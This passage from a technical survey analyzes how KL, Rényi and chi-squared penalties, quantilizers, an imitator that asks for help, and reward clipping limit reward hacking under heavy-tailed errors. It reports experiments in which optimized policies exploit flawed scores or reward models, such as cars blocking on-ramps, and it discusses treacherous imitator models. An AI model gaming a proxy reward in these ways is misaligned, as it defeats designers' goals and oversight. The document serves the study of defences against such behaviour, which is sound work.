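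Under a limit of c, the optimizer can move a share c of the probability, and moving it counts the same against the limit whichever action receives it. The optimizer therefore moves the whole share to the best-scoring action. By Theorem 2, only actions that are optimal for the imperfect utility function can become more likely than under the base distribution. In the restaurant example, with a limit of 0.1, the optimizer moves a tenth of all visits from the canteen to the grill, which triples the grill's share.

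The limit is the same however rare the action was to begin with. At c = 1%, an action that the trusted person would never take can reach a probability of 1%, whereas any finite KL budget against the trusted person would keep it at zero.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL budget and changing the imitator. Their replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator ranks models of the person by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

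| | Approve | Refuse | Delete everything | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, weight 99% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model B, weight 1% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.699 | 0.30 | 0.001 | – |
| Asking imitator, α below 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

If A is the true model, the ordinary Bayesian average assigns deletion a probability of one in a thousand, which an optimizer can amplify, while the asking imitator assigns it zero. Adding a strange model to the top set can only lower the asking imitator's probabilities, so the modified predictors in Theorem 1 no longer help the optimizer.

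The guarantee has two parts. Let μ be the true model of the person and w its prior weight. If α is below δw, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the imitator ν_α never gives an action more probability than the person does, and so

KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

Every policy within a budget of b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the person, which closes the gap left by the triangle inequality. The same reasoning would help a quantilizer, since it could make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the person. The budget still matters for actions the person very rarely takes, because a KL limit restrains them only loosely.

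Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate their imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features and quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching it. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, its help requests averaged about 487 per run, or roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client quit.

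### What asking costs

The number of requests has a mathematical limit, but a weak one. The sum over all time of the cube of the asking probability is finite. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this and still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The limit itself is

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. For the travel agent, with equal prior weights, this comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, against the 487 requests in the simulation. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. A true model with a tenth of the prior weight makes it 10,000 times larger.

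The main dispute in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the forum post that presented the imitator, was whether such worst cases matter. If each wrong model errs at a different moment, the imitator may need a separate request to eliminate each one. Cohen thought this unrealistic because ordinary observations rule out many models at once. Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method for imitating people who behave deterministically, in which the number of requests depends on the ratio of the harmful models' total prior weight to the true model's. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, accepted the sketch but thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method unworkable.

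Cohen and Christiano disagreed about which model is simpler, and neither had a way to measure the difference. Cohen expected the true model to be shorter, because a treacherous one has to compute what the person would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it.

The guarantee also requires the true model to be among the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many settings. The α it requires depends on the true model's prior weight, which is unknown. If the top models disagree completely, the agent can only ask.

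The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a base for reinforcement learning. A natural substitute is an ensemble of separately trained imitators, with disagreement among them as the signal to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) gives a practical reason for caution. It tested a method that penalizes an agent when an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold set on the expert's data. For one type of policy, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so the agent received an almost uniformly positive reward, which gave it little guidance.

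Even a perfect version of the plan would limit what the agent can achieve. In the discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another reader thought that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does, because we can recognize a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

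A designer who needs only human-level work could leave out the optimizer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would pose a risk of human extinction. Their position is consistent with the earlier theorem, because a one-in-a-million behaviour stays that rare until something selects for it.

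## Stronger penalties and bounded rewards

Even when designers fully trust the base, a KL budget lets a heavy-tailed error raise the average score without limit at almost no divergence, and it lets a very rare action become common. A quantilizer's cap on density ratios prevents the first problem and greatly reduces the second. The Rényi divergences are a family of penalties between KL and this cap. Designers can also keep the KL penalty and bound the score.

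### What each limit needs from the error

Let w(a) be the density ratio P(a)/P0(a). The average error after optimization is the base's average of w·X, and Hölder's inequality separates the two. For any order α above 1, with b = α/(α − 1),

E_P[X] = E_P0[wX] ≤ (E_P0[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_P0[|X|^b])^(1/b).

Only the first factor depends on the optimizer. The Rényi divergence of order α measures the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

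D_α(P‖P0) = log(E_P0[w^α])/(α − 1).

Limiting this divergence to K nats keeps the first factor at or below exp(K/b). The average error is then bounded if |X|^b has a finite average under the base.

As the order rises to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio and b falls to 1, so a cap needs only a finite mean. At order 2, b is also 2. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of w under the base, and D₂ = log(1 + χ²). Subtracting the means first gives a sharper bound:

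E_P[X] − E_P0[X] ≤ √(χ² · variance of X).

As the order falls towards 1, the divergence approaches KL and b goes to infinity. KL requires more than finite moments. The average of exp(λX) under the base must be finite for some λ > 0, but for heavy-tailed errors it is infinite for every λ > 0.

If an error exceeds t with probability t^(−s), its moment of order b is finite only when b is below s. The order α must therefore exceed s/(s − 1), which is 1.5 for the tail t⁻³ and 3 for the heavier tail t^(−1.5).

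| Limit on P | What the error needs | Tail t⁻³ | Tail t^(−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on density ratios | Finite mean | Protects | Protects |
| Rényi, order 4 | Finite moment of order 4/3 | Protects | Protects |
| Chi-squared (order 2) | Finite variance | Protects | Fails |
| Rényi, order 1.4 | Finite moment of order 3.5 | Fails | Fails |
| KL | Finite exponential moment | Fails | Fails |

The failures are real, not just gaps in the proof. The earlier example policy raises the probability of an error above t to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 points to the average error. The next table gives this policy's divergence from the base in nats.

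| Tail and threshold | KL | Order 2 | Order 4 | Log of largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³, threshold 1,000 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| t⁻³, threshold 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| t^(−1.5), threshold 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| t^(−1.5), threshold 1,000,000 | 0.00008 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

The penalty rises with the threshold when a limit protects against reward errors, but shrinks towards zero when the limit fails, as happens for chi-squared with the heavier tail.

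Stretched-exponential and lognormal errors have finite moments of every order but no finite exponential moment. Penalizing Rényi divergence of any order above 1 therefore limits the damage from these errors, but penalizing KL divergence does not.

The same inequalities tighten the quantilizer's guarantee when designers know the variance of the error. A quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is at most 1/q − 1, so its average error is at most the base's average plus √(1/q − 1) standard deviations. For the tail t⁻³ and q = 1%, this bound is 10.1, while the original bound, k/q, is 150. Even if the score ranked outputs purely by their error, the quantilizer's average error would be 7.0.

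Chi-squared divergence also gives a tighter limit on the average error of best-of-n, because that divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. For n = 64 and the same tail, the average error cannot exceed 6.3, whereas multiplying the base's average error by n gives a limit of 96.

### Rare actions under a Rényi budget

To limit the probability of a catastrophic action, we can apply Hölder's inequality to a variable that equals 1 when the action occurs and 0 otherwise. If the action has base probability p, a budget of K nats at order α keeps its new probability at or below

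(p · e^K)^(1/b).

At infinite order, b is 1 and the bound is the quantilizer's cap. At order 2, the bound is the square root of that cap.

| Limit of 10 nats on | p of one in a billion | p of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 52% | 39% |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.47% | 0.015% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 0.032% | 0.00018% |
| Largest density ratio | 0.0022% | 0.0000022% |

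Making the base a thousand times safer reduces the worst case by a factor of 1,000 under a cap, by a factor of about 32 under an order-2 budget, and hardly at all under KL. An order-2 budget is therefore much better than KL, but it still requires a much safer base than a quantilizer does.

Stronger penalties are also harder to measure from samples. Suppose an optimized model takes an action once in 10,000 responses and the base model takes it once in a trillion. The action contributes 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence, but a sample of a thousand responses has a 90% chance of not including it, so the measured divergence could look small.

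### The Rényi optimum

The policy with the highest average score within a Rényi budget has a simple form. Zhang and colleagues prove that its density ratio is proportional to

max(U(a) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the budget determines the threshold t. The proof requires the score to have a finite moment of order b, the condition from the ladder above. If the budget is at least log(1/m), where m is the base probability of the top score, the optimum simply moves everything to the top-scoring actions.

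At order 2, the density ratio increases linearly with reward above the threshold. As the order increases, the exponent approaches zero, so every action above the threshold gets nearly the same ratio and the policy approaches a quantilizer. As the order approaches 1, the rule approaches the exponential weighting produced by a KL penalty.

Extreme scores have limited influence because the weight grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at t with this effect, but the truncation removes actions with low scores.

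The difference is easy to see for the shellfish stall whose rating a software fault has raised to 5,000. If a designer subtracts β·χ² from the average score, and no action's probability falls to zero, the optimum is

w(a) = 1 + (U(a) − mean U)/(2β).

With the chi-squared penalty, the visitor goes to the stall 25% of the time at β = 1, about 2.5% at β = 10, and about 0.26% at β = 100. With a KL penalty, the visitor goes there nearly every time at all three settings. Raising β under the chi-squared penalty gradually weakens the fault's influence, but one enormous score still affects the choice far more than it would with a quantilizer, which ignores the score's size.

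Zhang and colleagues also limit how much any policy can raise the average score. Their Theorem 5.2 covers scores whose distance r from the base's average satisfies the stretched-exponential condition from the first section with exponent θ. For a constant C that measures the scale of r, the rise is at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on α and θ. For any fixed budget this is finite, even for the heavy tails with θ below 1 that defeat KL.

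The theorem does not cover power laws, whose tails are heavier than its condition allows for any θ. Hölder's inequality covers some of them, but only if the budget's order is high enough for the tail. For example, an order-2 budget still allows unlimited scores when the tail is t^(−1.5).

The theorem's bound also stays positive when the divergence is zero, even though the policy is then identical to the base and gains nothing. For θ = 1/2 and order 2, the bound at zero divergence is at least 8.9C. The chi-squared bound shrinks to zero with the divergence, so it is more useful for small changes. The theorem's bound is better for large changes because it grows like a power of D_α, while the chi-squared bound grows exponentially in D₂.

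### Training with Rényi penalties

In the same experiments that showed a collapse under KL, Zhang and colleagues also tested every whole-number order from 1, which is KL, to 10. They used the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the same training scores raised to powers of up to 10. The same separate model evaluated the results, and they call its score the "gold" reward.

At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off instead of collapsing. Over the range that training reached, a higher training score generally went with a higher gold reward. The contrast was similar in the version with random heavy-tailed noise.

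These results support the theory, but they probably overstate the advantage that higher orders would have at equal penalty strength. Every run used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence of a given policy never falls as the order rises. The higher-order runs therefore faced a penalty at least as large for the same change in behaviour. Some of their stability may come from changing the policy less, which a stronger KL penalty might also have achieved.

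The heavy tails were also artificial. If the original scores were normal, raising them to a power would leave every moment finite, so every order above 1 would have some guarantee. But the guarantee could be weak. The signed eighth power of a standard normal score has a standard deviation of about 1,400, so a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01 would allow the average to rise by up to 142 points.

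Zhang and colleagues compared KL with orders 2 and 4 in their reward-attack test, where a model learned to exploit a weakness in a reward model. The higher orders reduced the extreme scores, especially order 4. A separate reward model's score also levelled off instead of falling. This is better evidence than the results with artificial tails, because the optimizer itself found the extreme scores. But a stable score from a second reward model does not show that the text was good.

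### Why accuracy on the base carries over

Designers usually check a reward model on outputs from the base. Let ε² be its mean squared error there. By Hölder's inequality at order 2, its average absolute error on an optimized policy's outputs is at most

ε · √(1 + χ²).

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) uses this property to argue for chi-squared penalties. A small KL divergence doesn't give a comparable assurance, because the policy could concentrate on the few outputs where the reward model is badly wrong.

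An example with best-of-n shows that the bound is nearly the best possible. Suppose one response in n has a score that is too high by √n·ε, and all other scores are correct, so the mean squared error is ε². When n is large, best-of-n draws the bad response about 63% of the time. If that response ranks first whenever it is drawn, the selected response's score is too high by about 0.63√n·ε on average, close to the bound of 0.71√n·ε. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves more generally that, in the worst case, best-of-n loses at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and √n·ε, so drawing more samples can increase the loss from a fixed average error.

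Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log w(a) as the response's score, up to a constant, and adjusts the model so that preferred responses score higher. Their method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w, which amounts to combining a KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The KL penalty keeps every response's probability above zero, which the conversion from scores to probabilities requires.

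For scores with range R, the optimum under the combined penalty has density ratios of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. With β = 0.001, they are about 1,000 and 10⁴³⁴. A given β allows different amounts of optimization under the two penalties, so designers using the combined penalty might choose a smaller β. But halving β only about doubles the limit under the combined penalty, while it squares the limit under KL alone.

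The main theorem compares the trained model with any other policy. Let C be that policy's average density ratio, which equals one plus its chi-squared divergence from the base. With n preference pairs, and up to factors that depend on the model class and the chosen confidence, the trained model's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

e^(2R) · √(C/n).

The trained model can therefore perform nearly as well as policies that the base covers well. A policy that always gives a response the base gives one time in a million has a C of one million, so matching its performance to the same accuracy takes a million times as much data as matching the base's.

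This guarantee assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and R, so it does not cover heavy-tailed ones. The amount of data needed grows at least as fast as e^(4R), and raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies that factor by nearly nine million. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the standard model of preferences, in which a response with a much higher reward wins almost every comparison. Further comparisons then provide little information about the size of the difference.

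### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Chi-squared penalties can also protect against a badly designed score, as long as the score correlates with the goal on ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with true utility under the base. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting lower true utility than the base.

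By this definition, the restaurant rating would not count as a proxy. Its correlation with meal quality under the residents' choices is −0.007, because the overrated grill cancels the agreement between rating and quality across the other two restaurants.

Measure U and V in standard deviations from their base averages. We can then write U = rV + e, where the remainder e has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r² under the base. The chi-squared bound limits the average of e after optimization, so

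E_P[V] ≥ (1/r) · (E_P[U] − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, true utility has improved. Designers who know r can estimate the right-hand side without observing V after optimization. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case over every utility function with correlation r:

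E_P[V] ≥ r·E_P[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_P[U]²).

The improvement comes from regressing V on U instead of U on V. The part of V that U does not predict is uncorrelated with U, so the share of the divergence that only raises U cannot affect that part. If the density ratio is a straight-line function of the score, χ² equals E_P[U]² and the second term disappears. For r = 0.9, each standard deviation gained in the score then guarantees a gain of at least 0.9 standard deviations in true utility, compared with 0.63 from the first bound.

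A strong chi-squared penalty produces exactly this kind of density ratio. In the original units, the change in average utility is

covariance of U and V/(2β),

so any positive correlation is enough for an improvement. This holds even when the error is heavy-tailed, provided the variances are finite.

The result no longer applies once β is small enough to give some actions zero probability. Suppose utility is normal with standard deviation 1 and the independent error has a t⁻³ tail. Average utility peaks at about 1.1 when β is around 0.14, then falls to 0.7 at β = 0.02 and 0.2 at β = 0.0026. The chi-squared penalty keeps the score finite, but making β too small still loses most of the gain in utility.

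The correlation is hard to estimate when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a designer measures r = 0.9 on ordinary behaviour, where V has a standard deviation of 1. If one action in a billion does a million units of harm, the standard deviation of V is actually about 32, and the true correlation is about 0.03. A sample of ordinary size would not include any such action.

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing how often two policies reach each situation, instead of how they act in each one, because small changes in action can accumulate. In their insulin-dosing task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the base policy but drove glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. For a language model that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

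Both ideas were tested on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. "Visits" means the penalty compared how often the policies reached each combination of situation and action.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
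| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimizing the score led to much worse behaviour than the base in every task. For example, the traffic score rewarded average speed, so automated cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway moving. Comparing visits mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared in the pandemic and insulin tasks, while chi-squared had a clear advantage over KL in the gridworld. For the language model, the 0.13-point difference between the penalties was smaller than the spread between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method's results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward,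 which designers cannot normally observe.

Liu and colleagues trained policies directly against their worst case. These policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their true rewards remained competitive. The better worst-case results are partly expected, because Liu and colleagues trained on the measure they later reported. They also excluded from their evaluation any trajectories that entered situations the base had never visited, and separately reported how often this happened. The correlation places no limit on harm in those situations.

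Such visits occurred partly because both methods use a neural network to estimate density ratios. In theory, the ratio is infinite wherever the base policy never goes, which should keep the optimized policy away, but Laidlaw and colleagues' network had too little training to detect this. Training it longer greatly reduced the visits. Liu and colleagues found no such visits in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but they caution that the network may have been unable to recognize rare events.

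### Adapting the penalty to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* describes a method for choosing between KL and chi-squared for each prompt. The paper uses "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score near the maximum of 1. It models the share of outputs within u of that maximum as u^(1/κ), so a larger κ means a heavier tail. The share of outputs scoring above 0.99 is 10% when κ = 2 and one in 10 billion when κ = 0.2.

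When κ is large, the method uses a penalty close to chi-squared, since many outputs already score well and aggressive selection gains little. When κ is small, it moves towards KL in order to find the rare high scores. It sets the order at

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, and gives each sampled output the weight

(1 + (α − 1)·U/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.1 and α = 2, an output with the top score gets 11 times the weight of one with a score of zero. The ratio rises to 36 at α = 1.5 and to about 22,000 as α approaches 1.

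The tests covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tasks, with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n and exponential weighting often improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. A purely chi-squared rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule also avoided the decline and reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared rule.

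This is useful evidence for adjusting the amount of optimization, but it does not test protection against heavy-tailed errors, because the scores are bounded and κ describes the scores, not their errors. The rule may even make rare catastrophes more likely. If one dangerous output scores near the maximum and almost nothing else does, κ is small and the rule favours that output more strongly. Sampling still limits the increase in that output's probability to a factor of n.

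The estimate of κ is also noisy. The method applies the Hill estimator to only the top √n scores. With 50 samples, it uses about seven scores, and the standard error is nearly 40% of the estimate. *Best-of-Tails* acknowledges this problem and notes that a score distribution with several peaks can distort the estimate.

### Clipping the score

Clipping replaces every score above a chosen limit with that limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because the average score can no longer grow without bound as the KL divergence approaches zero. The power-law exploit that gained 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats would gain about 0.01 points if the designer clipped scores at 1,000.

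A limit that high gives little protection when the KL budget is larger. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% still adds 10 points to the expected score and uses 0.15 nats. To protect against ordinary budgets, the designer has to clip at a score that the base policy reaches fairly often.

Suppose an output from the base distribution scores at or above the clipping limit with probability q. All such outputs then tie for the top score, so by the earlier bound for KL-penalized optima, no density ratio exceeds 1/q at any β. As β shrinks to zero, the optimum approaches a quantilizer with the same q. For the tail t⁻³, clipping at 10 gives q = 0.1% and a largest ratio of 1,000. Clipping at a common score therefore gives a KL-penalized optimum the strongest protection in the ladder, but it treats all scores above the limit as equal.

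Bounding rewards can cause serious problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. As Kwa and colleagues point out, if designers clip a stock-trading agent's reward at both ends, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on 999 days in 1,000 and loses 10,000 on the remaining day. The second loses about 8 per day on average. If daily rewards are clipped to between −5 and 5, however, its average reward is about 1.99, higher than the safe strategy's.

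Profit was an accurate score in this example before clipping, but the bounded score is wrong by 9,995 on the day of the crash. Clipping only large gains would avoid this mistake, but the agent would ignore real opportunities. Kwa and colleagues consider clipping less of a problem when the original reward was not the true goal. In research on Atari games, for instance, developers commonly clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1.

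Clipping also doesn't stop optimization from favoring a harmful action rated exactly at the limit. Reducing the shellfish stall's faulty rating from 5,000 to 5 keeps the stall from dominating the policy. But it still ties with the grill for the top rating, so optimizing with a KL penalty at β = 0.5 makes visits to it about ten times as common as under the base. Reducing the harm requires a stronger limit on density ratios, a safer base or a rating that reflects the danger.
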